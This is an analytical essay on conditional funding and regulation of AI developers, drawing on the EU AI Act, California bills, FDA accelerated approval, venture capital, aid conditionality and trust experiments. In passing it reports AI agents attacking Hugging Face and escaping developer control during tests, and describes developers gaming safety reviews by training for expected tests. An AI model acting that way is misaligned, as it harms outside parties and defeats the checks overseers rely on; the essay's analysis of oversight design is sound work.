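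In August 2026 the grace period ended and the Commission's powers began. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission may still take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

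The Commission's leniency expired after a year, so the Commission did not have to accuse anyone or prove a breach to end it, as California still would. It gained its powers automatically, though it will still need some resolve to impose a large fine.

### Should a certificate protect a developer from lawsuits?

California legislators have considered a more generous bargain. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, as introduced in February 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence, or safe harbour, if sued over an injury or damage to property. Legislators have since amended the bill, which may no longer include that defence.

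The argument for such a defence is that lawsuits are slow and unpredictable. A small developer may not know what a jury will consider careful, and it may be unable to get insurance. With certification, it knows in advance what to do. Certifiers could also update their standards faster than a legislature could change the law.

The defence risks protecting careless developers who get certified. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a stake of 10 would take care if it had to pay outsiders more than about 12 after a failure. Suppose a certificate cancels this payment. If careful developers get one 95% of the time and careless ones 30%, the payment has to exceed about 16 to have the same effect. If careless developers get one 80% of the time, it has to exceed about 56, because a careless developer would usually be protected when something went wrong.

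A safe harbour can work with a mediocre certifier if uncertified developers face very large penalties and can afford to pay them. With the same certifier but small penalties, the safe harbour makes developers less careful than ordinary liability would. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, since developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1405 addresses the quality of the checks instead. As drafted in 2025, it would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, set rules for their independence, and let the public report misconduct by them. It offered developers no protection from lawsuits. The two bills fit together well, because a legal defence based on a certificate is only as reliable as the auditors who issue it. Even with enrolment, an official would have to repeat some of the audits, as the researchers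 did in Gujarat, to find out which auditors were wrong.

### What do public buyers and computing programmes require?

A government that buys or funds AI can write conditions into the contract without a new law. Few public programmes for AI developers seem to have set safety conditions this way. SPRIND's published milestones, for example, concern technology and business.

The EuroHPC award is a documented exception, because its winner had to commit to complying with the AI Act in exchange for a year of supercomputer time. The Act already applies to the winner, but the commitment could give the funder its own remedy if the award contract treats a breach of the Act as a reason to stop the remaining computing hours. The funder could do that much faster than a regulator can complete a case.

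The United States has set tougher terms as a buyer. In July 2025, Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to include these principles in new contracts. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

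This is almost a complete conditional contract, with a stated duty, time to correct problems and a consequence for failing. Agencies have no similar clause on safety, such as a duty to report incidents to the buyer. Vagueness can't be the reason, because neutrality is no easier to define than safety. The government chose to use its purchasing power to require neutrality instead.

Developers can also set conditions on governments. In early 2026, the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had a respectable argument that elected governments should decide how to use lawful tools. Still, other developers could see that they might lose a large customer if they insisted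 on a safety condition. *Not For Private Gain* has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed the company's contract with the department.

| Arrangement | What the government gives, and when | Who checks | What the government can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring agreements, 2025 | A decision not to object, at once | The two attorneys general | Very little without going to court |
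| White House commitments, 2023 | An endorsement, at once | Nobody in particular | The endorsement |
| White House accord, 2026 | An endorsement, and restraint so far over binding rules | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | The endorsement and the restraint |
| European code, first year | Good-faith treatment for 12 months | The Commission | Nothing further, since the leniency expired by itself |
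| SB 813, as introduced | A defence against some lawsuits, after certification | A private certifier licensed by the state | The certifier's licence |
| Federal contracts under the 2025 order | Payment during the contract | The agency that buys the model | The rest of the contract, plus removal costs |
| EuroHPC award | Supercomputer time over one year | The funder | The remaining hours, if the contract allows it |

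California may be able to recover some of the bargaining power it gave up in 2025. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum requires it to notify the state of a share sale only if control or the nonprofit's special shares would change, but investors will want to know whether OpenAI is keeping its agreement. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of the coalition that asked Bonta to revisit the deal, warned that his inaction would leave "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors", according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta could offer to confirm in writing each year that OpenAI had complied, in return for incident reports and a properly staffed safety committee. If OpenAI broke its promises, he could refuse the next confirmation without going to court.

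## What happened when other fields gave support before a record existed?

In October 2025 Bonta had to decide on OpenAI's restructuring before anyone could know how the new company would behave. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make similar decisions about cancer drugs, because the best evidence takes years to collect and some patients will die in the meantime. Investors in start-ups, lenders to poor countries and funders of science also commit money early, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

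### Drugs on sale before the proof

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do. The FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out diligently.

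*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each covering one drug for one use. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Ten had been withdrawn, and seven still had trials in progress after a median of 6.3 years.

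The FDA had given regular approval to the other 29, so at least nine got it without showing either benefit. This was possible because the FDA accepts surrogate measures in many confirmatory trials too. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval that Liu and his co-authors looked at, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on the time before the cancer got worse. The FDA granted one despite a negative trial. A company can therefore meet the condition without showing the benefit that the condition was supposed to confirm.

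Some of the drugs outside the 43% may still have been useful. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that the researchers counted only confirmatory trials, so they may have missed benefits that appeared in other large studies with longer follow-up. The share rises to 51% if we leave out the seven unfinished trials.

Failed drugs also seem to be leaving the market sooner. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal for drugs without a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. That fall is probably overstated, because by 2023 nobody could have observed a nine-year delay for a drug approved in 2017. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

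Trials stall after approval partly because the company is already selling the drug, so a negative result can only hurt it. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Some companies had not finalised a trial plan or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

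Congress responded in 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), says the agency generally intends to use this power. It would expect the trial to have a realistic completion date, evidence that the company can meet it, and patients already enrolled. If recruiting patients after approval looks especially hard, the company may have to finish enrolment before approval. The FDA may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection whose next outbreak has not begun.

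The law also lets the FDA set enrolment targets and milestones, and requires a progress report about every 180 days. A company that misses the targets through lack of diligence can lose its approval through a faster procedure. Lack of diligence was already a ground for withdrawal, but the FDA can now judge it against definite targets.

The FDA started refusing drugs on these grounds before it explained them. In March 2024 it turned down Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the enrolment status of its trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* quotes a Regeneron executive who complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant. The complaint was fair, and in its draft guidance the FDA addresses it by asking companies to propose benchmarks and discuss them with the agency before they apply.

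California's attorney general could have used the same approach with OpenAI. He gave the company a year to appoint a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. He could have asked for that appointment, and for staff to support the safety committee, before he agreed not to object. A backer can do this with any part of a condition that the developer can start early, and should prioritize the parts the developer is most likely to put off.

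A delay can also be informative. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that eventually became regular ones. Its results suggest that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest, so doctors and patients should treat a late trial as a warning. That pattern may be partly statistical, since a large effect shows up sooner than a small one. A backer whose developer keeps postponing a safety review should probably still worry, because a developer that expects a good result has good reason to hurry.

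### What would patients have lost by waiting?

Early permission has also had benefits. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, received cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access added 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

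Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the benefit. More than half of the patients took drugs that had no proven effect on survival, and 17% took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Requiring full proof would have spared those patients but delayed the three successes, and the regulator could not have known in advance which three they would be. These figures are rough because they come from a model that extends trial results to ordinary patients.

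*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive. The researchers compared patients' outcomes outside trials and found improvements over existing treatments for most of the drugs they studied. Some of them work at Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and comparisons of this sort can be skewed by differences between the patients who get a new drug and those who don't. But Naci and colleagues, who are critical of the programme, also found that it saved many years of life, so the case for early approval does not depend on this study.

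AI developers can make the same argument when a model might speed up medicine or science, but it is weaker in one respect, because their work can put at risk people who have not agreed to it. A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in the hope of a personal benefit, usually on a doctor's advice, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

A drug also stays the same while researchers study it. A three-year confirmatory trial would be of little use for an AI model that its developer replaces after six months. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA, while an AI developer that dislikes one backer's terms can often find another backer. Governments granting a legal permission are in the position most like the FDA's, so the FDA's experience is more useful to an attorney general than to a donor.

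### How venture capitalists keep their hold

Venture capitalists can't forbid a start-up from doing anything, but they gain similar control by giving it too little money to finish, so that the founders must come back for more. Earlier calculations showed how this staging can direct money towards careful developers if the reviews are good. Studies of real investors show when they take the trouble to stage funding and what they look for.

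*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries that had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research, or had a market value far above the book value of their assets. If a company fails, investors can recover some money by selling its machines, but its half-finished research may be worth nothing. Researchers can also spend money on what interests them, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether this serves the company. Frequent reviews limit how much an investor can lose before discovering a problem.

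By this logic, an AI laboratory with no product should receive small sums and frequent reviews. But Gompers's findings describe what investors do when they can choose the terms, and a company in as much demand as Discovery Loop can usually refuse to take its funding in instalments. Its investors may still have privately divided their $1.2 billion that way.

Investors also write conditions into each contract. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 funding rounds in 119 American companies, most signed between 1996 and early 1999. About 38% of the rounds went to companies with no revenue. Only 17% went to founders who had already taken a company public or sold one to a public company, so most investors had little record to rely on.

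In about 15% of rounds, and 20% of first rounds, investors held back part of the money they had promised until the company met a target or took an agreed step. In two cases, they paid only 5% of the money at the start. Usually, though, they funded the company for a limited time and negotiated a new price when it needed more.

The contracts shifted control of the company more often than they held back money. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of rounds if the company met all its targets and the founders stayed, and in 69% if it missed its targets. One contract gave investors voting control if profits before interest and tax fell below an agreed amount. When a company did very well, the investors gave control back. In 95% of rounds, their special shares would turn into ordinary ones if the company listed on a stock exchange on good enough terms, typically at three times the price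 the investors had paid.

| In Kaplan and Strömberg's contracts | All rounds | First rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the promised money depends on targets or agreed steps | 15% | 20% |
| Investors have a voting majority if all goes well | 53% | 41% |
| Investors have a voting majority if the company misses its targets | 69% | 61% |
| Founders lose some shares if they leave early | 41% | 48% |

A threat to take control of a company is more believable than a threat to stop funding it. Investors have more reason to carry it out, because once they take over the board they can replace the chief executive and keep the company alive. A safety condition could work the same way. After a failed review, for example, the backer might keep funding the developer but gain the right to appoint two directors or to approve each release.

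OpenAI's directors already had control in November 2023, but it was of little use once the staff threatened to leave. Venture capitalists partly protect themselves against such departures. Besides the rules on founders' shares, about 70% of the contracts barred founders from joining a competitor. But these terms bind a few founders, not 700 employees, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements.

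The 14 investment firms in the study had a relationship with Kaplan and Strömberg and were probably better than average. The study describes what skilled investors wrote into their contracts, but it did not test whether those terms made companies do better.

### Dressing up for the review

*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show how staged financing can backfire. If an investor can abandon the project after a disappointing result, the founder has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing. A founder who knows when the next review is coming might bring forward next quarter's sales, or put the engineers to work on a demonstration and leave a serious fault for later. The investor then learns less from the review, and the company may be worse off for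 having prepared for it.

Their remedy is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. If a founder makes the company look good enough to survive the review, the shares also look attractive, so the investor is more likely to make the exchange and take part of the founder's future profit. Exaggeration can therefore cost the founder money in a way that it does not under a plain mixture of loans and shares.

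AI developers have the same temptation before a safety review. They can train a model to do well on the tests they expect, or switch on monitoring a week before the assessor arrives. Convertible loans would not prevent this, because investors decide whether to convert based on the company's value, not its safety. A backer would need another way to penalize false claims of safety.

Developers could be allowed to choose how much liability to accept. Suppose the last instalment is worth 5 to a developer, but it must agree to pay 100 if its project fails. With the failure rates used earlier, this promise costs a careful developer 1 on average and a careless one 10, so only the careful developer gains by signing. This works only if the developer knows which type it is and can still pay 100 after a failure.

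A more basic limitation of venture capital as a model for safety is that investors use all these tools to protect their own returns. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a stake of 10 expected to earn 7.9 with care and 9 without. An investor that owned half the company would expect 3.95 with care and 4.5 without, so it would prefer a careless developer too. Better staging would make the founders act more in that investor's interest, which might leave outsiders worse off. The methods can still work for a backer with other goals, but it would have to choose different targets and pay people who know how to check them.

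### Why did lenders pay for broken promises?

Unlike venture capitalists, aid agencies had a public purpose. In the 1980s, they moved from paying for roads and dams towards paying for reform. Structural adjustment loans were designed as conditional support. The World Bank or another lender gave a government money in return for changes such as lower trade barriers or the sale of state companies, often in tranches with conditions attached to each.

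Svensson examined 200 of these programmes and reports in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006) that governments that carried out the promised reforms received no larger a share of the committed money than those that did not. If lenders had taken their own conditions seriously, the reformers should have received a larger share.

His explanation is that the lender's own staff have little reason to withhold money. Once an agency has committed money to one country, it typically has no other use for it, so refusing to pay frees nothing to spend elsewhere. Unspent money looks bad to the board and may lead to a smaller budget next year. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months. Only 2% of the staff interviewed there said that promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed.

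Svensson's lender pays because its officials gain from spending and lose nothing when the reform fails, whereas Dewatripont and Maskin's lender pays again to save an investment. A company with an annual budget for AI partnerships, or a government that has announced a billion-euro programme, may have the same weakness as Svensson's lender even if it could withdraw without losing money. Backers should therefore look at how they reward the employee who decides whether to release the next payment.

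*Why conditional aid does not work* (Svensson, 2003) proposes promising aid to a group of countries and dividing it by performance. Suppose a lender sets aside 20 for each of five countries. If one breaks its promises, the lender has no other use for that country's 20. If the lender instead promises 100 to the whole group, the other four have a claim on whatever the first one forfeits. Svensson argues that linking the decision to commit money with the decision to pay it gives the lender a reason to reward good policies. Comparing the countries also helps the lender tell bad policy from bad luck, because a worldwide recession would hurt them all.

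SPRIND's programme resembles this, since ten teams compete for a shrinking number of places. A funder could run a similar contest for AI safety, but it would need a minimum standard. Otherwise the funder would have to reward the best developer even if all of them were careless. The contest could also encourage superficial safety measures, and developers competing for the money might be less willing to share safety techniques.

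### Can a condition create a reformer?

Even a lender that enforced its conditions might have achieved little. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) analysed nearly complete data on 182 World Bank loans made to support reforms and completed between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to managers, judged that 65 of them (36%) had failed.

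| Average or share in Dollar and Svensson's data | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that came to power democratically | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Weeks of staff time preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The Bank spent more time supervising programmes that failed, but staff naturally work harder on a programme that is already in trouble, so this doesn't show that supervision causes failure. Dollar and Svensson corrected for this by using factors that influenced the Bank's effort but, they argued, had no direct effect on whether reform succeeded. After the correction, neither more staff time nor more conditions made a measurable difference. Success depended mainly on domestic politics. They concluded that donors should identify reformers rather than expect to create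 them.

A backer that followed this advice would select recipients by what they had already done and give less support in exchange for promises. It would ask a government for its record on budgets and corruption, and support it without a long list of new demands. It would also have fewer bad projects to stop later, and so would need less courage.

An AI backer needs a record to select developers, but a new developer has none and an established one has only a partial one. The predictors in the aid study were mostly features of a country that a lender could see before it signed. The equivalents for a developer might be who can dismiss its chief executive, or whether employees can raise concerns without losing their jobs. These are sensible questions, but nobody has tested such features as predictors across dozens of developers, as Dollar and Svensson did with governments.

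Selecting recipients also caused problems in aid. Few of the poorest countries had the institutions that donors wanted. Svensson cites a World Bank finding that governments concentrated more on completing the planning documents that gave them access to money than on improving how they governed. Developers could treat a safety framework the same way if backers reward them for having one. Recipients who expect aid because they are poor also have less reason to become richer. A fund that gave the most to developers with the weakest safeguards would create a similar incentive.

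The evidence does not show that conditions are useless, because every programme in the study had a loan and Dollar and Svensson could not compare reform with and without conditional money. They suggest that a sincere reformer might want conditions, because a government that has promised the World Bank to keep tariffs low can more easily resist domestic lobbies. This only works if breaking the promise has consequences. More than a third of programmes failed and lenders mostly paid anyway, so private investors could learn very little from a government's signature on a loan.

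Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, also defends part of the lenders' record. He accepts that conditions do not produce lasting reform in unwilling countries, but argues that aid has improved policy choices overall. The disagreement is partly about what conditions are expected to do. They seem poorly suited to changing a government's mind, but may work well in helping it carry out reforms it already wants.

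An AI developer could be in the second position. Its leaders may want to delay a model but fear that investors will object or that the next chief executive will reverse the decision. A condition from a backer would give them an outside reason to stick to the delay. Anthropic, by contrast, didn't need an outsider's consent to drop its commitment to pause.

The number of backers also matters. In 2000 the median country receiving aid had 23 official donors. Svensson notes that Tanzania's government had to prepare about 2,000 reports for donors each year and receive more than 1,000 delegations. Anthropic and OpenAI have dozens of investors, customers and regulators who could each write their own safety questionnaire. Backers would get more from agreeing on one report and one assessor, which would also make it harder for a developer to play them off against each other.

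Aid is an imperfect comparison because the recipients were sovereign states. A lender could not replace a country's government after a bad review, and cutting aid often hurt people who had not broken the promise.

### Cash for schoolgirls in Malawi

In *Cash or Condition?*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) assigned conditions at random, unlike the aid and venture capital studies, in an experiment with adolescent girls in Malawi. Some girls' families received money only if the girl attended school regularly. Others received it with no condition, and a control group received nothing. The part given to the girl herself varied at random between $1 and $5 a month. The programme paid school fees for the girls with a condition and added the same amount to the unconditional transfers, so the two offers were worth the same. The main results cover 2,284 girls who were in school at the start.

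After two years, payments with and without a school attendance condition had both reduced the number of girls who dropped out, but the reduction without the condition was only 43% as large. Girls who had to attend school also did better in tests of English reading.

Teenage pregnancy and marriage, which neither payment depended on, were substantially less common among girls who received the unconditional money than among girls with the attendance rule. Baird and colleagues trace this difference entirely to girls who had left school. Girls who dropped out kept the unconditional payment but lost the conditional one, perhaps just when they most needed money of their own.

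So the condition helped most of the girls who met it and took support away from those who didn't. Which programme is better depends on how much one values schooling compared with preventing early marriage, and on how many girls will fail the condition no matter how much they want the money.

The same trade-off can arise with developers. Suppose one fails a safety review and loses all its funding. It still has its models, but it may have to dismiss the people who guard them. The backer would then have punished careless conduct but made an accident or theft more likely. The backer could avoid this by dividing its support, so that a failed review stops the money for expansion but not a smaller sum for securing existing models and responding to incidents.

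The comparison with AI developers doesn't extend much further. A teacher can count a girl's attendance every day, and attendance is close to the programme's goal, but nobody can count safety this way. Unlike AI developers, the girls had no rivals and bore most of the consequences of leaving school themselves. Developers with billions of dollars also don't risk the hardship that made the unconditional payments so valuable.

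### Why might a funder tolerate failure?

Science funding provides the best evidence for patience. The economist Gustavo Manso set out the theory in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). A researcher can use a method known to work fairly well or try a new one that may be much better or useless. Trying new methods usually leads to early failures, and if funders punish those failures, researchers will stay with what they know.

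As a simplified example, suppose a researcher has two years. The known method has a 50% chance of working each year. The new method has a 35% chance of working every time and a 65% chance of never working.

With secure funding, the researcher can try the new method first. If it works, the second year will succeed too. If it fails, the researcher can return to the known method. This produces 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 1.025 successes on average, slightly more than the 1 expected from using the known method throughout.

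If the funder stops after any failure, exploring produces on average 0.35 × 2, or 0.70 successes, while the known method produces 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.75. The researcher now does better with the known method, so the threat to stop encourages caution even though the funder never asked for it.

| Average number of successes in two years | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.025 |
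| Funding stops after a failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Manso found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates failure early, and may even reward it, but pays well for success later, so it is still conditional. Florian Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* by having people run a simulated lemonade stand. Some received a fixed wage regardless of results, some a share of profits throughout, and some a share of profits only in the second half. The last group explored more and was the most likely to find the best way to run the stand.

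Real scientists work under contracts that differ in similar ways. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, chooses people and lets them change direction. Its grants last five years, are usually renewed at least once, and are phased out gradually if HHMI decides to stop. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, normally pays for a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving when a researcher applies for renewal.

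The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than this comparison group and 96% more papers that were among the most cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier paper.

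The increase in both hits and flops suggests that these scientists took more risks. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, they would probably have had more hits and fewer flops. But HHMI did not choose them at random, and its judges may have noticed a willingness to take risks that the economists could not measure. The scientists also received generous funding and detailed feedback, so the study does not show how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure alone.

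Start-ups show a similar pattern. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang measured how long venture capitalists had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more patient investors were more innovative after they went public. Investors can therefore fund a company in stages and still be patient, provided they don't treat every bad result as a reason to leave.

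### Patience when outsiders bear the cost

When an experiment in these studies failed, the funder lost some money and the scientist lost some time. The case for exploring is weaker when failure also harms other people. In the example above, exploring was worth only 0.025 successes more than using the known method, and the new method failed in the first year 65% of the time. If each of those failures harmed outsiders by the equivalent of 4% of a success, the expected harm would be 0.026 successes, slightly more than the gain. The researcher and the funder would both still want to explore, because the harm falls on others.

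AI developers can still explore, since many of their failures hurt nobody. A safety team may spend two years on a way of detecting deception that turns out not to work, and lose only the money. Patient funding like HHMI's seems well suited to such work, because the most valuable discoveries are hard to predict and a yearly target would push the team towards easy ones. Holmström and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured tasks leads to the same conclusion.

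Releasing a dangerous model, or doing a large training run for one, is different from pursuing research that may fail. HHMI's biologists may pursue an idea that fails, but they still have to follow the safety rules for handling dangerous microbes. A funder can tolerate disappointing results without tolerating an infection that escapes from the lab. An AI backer could make the same distinction in a contract by promising not to withdraw money because research produced nothing, while keeping strict conditions on containment, security and release.

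The line is hard to draw when exploration is dangerous. Researchers who want to find out whether a model can break into computers have to let it try, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such tests. The research may have been worth doing, but the developer could not settle that by pointing to the value of bold experiments, because some of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Before tolerating failures in such work, a backer would want to know that an outsider had checked the containment.

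### How close is AI development to these fields?

Four factors explain most of the differences between these fields: the results, the power to stop, who suffers from failure, and whether the two sides expect to deal with each other again. The last factor lets a backer penalize bad conduct the next time the recipient needs something. A drug company that neglects one trial will soon want the FDA's approval for another drug, and a scientist who wastes one grant will have to apply for the next. AI developers also keep coming back for money and permission. But a backer cannot rely on punishing them later if the first serious failure might be irreversible, or if the developer will have better offers by then.

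| Field | Can the backer observe results? | Can it stop its support? | Who bears the harm of failure? | Does the relationship repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | Yes, through trials that take years | Yes, but withdrawal has taken 3.6 to 9.9 years | Patients, and insurers who pay for the drug | Yes, with each new drug |
| Venture capital | Yes, mostly as sales, profits and share prices | Yes, at the next round, if the company needs the money | Investors and founders, though outsiders can suffer too | Often for several rounds |
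| Loans for reform | Partly, through evaluations that rely on judgement | Yes in law, but lenders seldom did | Citizens of the borrowing country | Yes, often for decades |
| Cash transfers in Malawi | Yes, as attendance, test scores and marriages | Yes, every month | Mostly the girls themselves | For two years |
| Science | Yes, slowly, through papers and citations | Yes, at renewal | Mostly the funder and the scientist | Yes, through renewals and new grants |
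| AI development | Capabilities and some incidents, but not yet safety as a whole | Sometimes, though other backers may replace the money and nobody can recall a published model | Potentially anyone, including people who never used the model | Yes, but each new model may bring new dangers |

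## Do conditions damage trust, or help to build it?

A backer that expects to deal with a developer for years needs the developer's staff to volunteer information as well as comply, because conditions can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. An engineer who sees a model do something odd can report it, or wait to see whether anyone asks. If the backer treats the developer as a suspect, the developer's lawyers may advise it to pass every required check and volunteer nothing else. The backer would then know less than it did before it set the condition, even if all the paperwork was complete.

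OpenAI's recent experience supports this objection, because California's complaint uses the company's own count of the times it lost control of agents. Lawyers at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

### A game about trust

The objection also has experimental support, much of it from variations on one game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave two strangers $10 each. The first could send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second then chose how much to return. If the first player sends all $10, the second has $40, and returning half leaves each with $20. But a selfish second player returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing.

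According to EconPort's summary of *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent money. The average amount sent was $5.16, and the average return was about 50 cents less. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that people who trusted also lost money on average in many later studies.

Returns varied widely around the average. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and 12 others returned more than their partners had sent. A donor with many small grants might accept an average loss of 50 cents on every $5, but a backer worried about a catastrophe has to consider the 12 who kept nearly everything, however generous the others were.

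Berg and colleagues then gave new players a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. First players sent about the same amount as before, $5.36, but now got back $6.46. The improvement was significant only at the 10% level. The summary covered only other people's behavior, so players knew nothing about their own partners.

### What does a threatened fine do?

In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), each investor said how much money the other player, the trustee, should return. In 24 pairs, the investor could only ask. In another 45, the investor could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than requested. Each pair played once and anonymously, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

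| Average result, in money units | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Sent by the investor | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Returned by the trustee | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final amount | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened a fine got less back, partly because they had also sent less. After allowing for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still lowered the return by about 4.6 units. Investors who could have threatened a fine but visibly chose not to did best, and all of their trustees returned something.

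Investors chose whether to threaten, so the last two columns do not compare randomly assigned groups. Across all 45 pairs, investors with the power to fine ended with 10.7 units on average, against 11.3 for those without it. Having the power made little difference overall, but how investors used it mattered.

The effect of threatening a penalty also depended on how much investors asked for. When they asked for no more than an equal split, the share returned was 43% without the threat and 35% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When they asked for more, the share returned fell from 60% to 22% with the threat. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people resent a penalty that enforces an unfair demand. If so, a developer may accept a penalty that protects the public more readily than one that increases the backer's profit.

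A later experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. The researchers imposed some of the fines at random, so those fines revealed nothing about the investor's opinion of the trustee. Trustees reacted in much the same way whether or not the investor had chosen the fine. When the demand was large compared with the fine, most returned nothing, and when it was small, they typically returned what the investor had asked for.

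The fine may therefore have worked as a price. In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, investors who threatened the fine asked for about 14 units back on average, and a trustee could avoid returning them by paying a fine of 4. A company facing a small penalty for neglecting an expensive safety duty could make the same calculation without feeling insulted. In that case, the backer would do better to raise the penalty or reduce the demand than to drop the condition.

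### Minimum requirements and contracts

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied a milder condition. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another player, the principal. Each point given was worth double to the principal. The principal could let the agent choose freely or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

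With a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of about 23 points when free and 17.5 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, control raised the average from about 17 to 25, because the higher requirement left agents less room to show their annoyance. A backer that demands a token safety measure may therefore cause resentment and gain little safety.

These costs depend on the setting. Other researchers repeated the tests of the two lower minimums with 476 participants and mostly found small hidden costs, so principals who imposed a minimum earned more than those who did not. Another team reproduced the hidden costs among people with informal agreements but found they disappeared when the minimum bound both parties.

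Contracts may also stop people from learning about each other. Suppose two companies sign a contract not to use a cheap but polluting process, and both obey it. Each may conclude that only the contract restrained the other. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this idea in 2002 with another trust game. The first player could keep $8 or pass it to the second player, in which case it became $24. The second player could then split the $24 equally or keep $20 and return $4.

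With a binding contract, all the first players passed the money on. After two rounds, the researchers told them that the second player had rejected the contract, and only about 40% still passed it on. Among people who never had contracts, about 86% trusted their partner with the money at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

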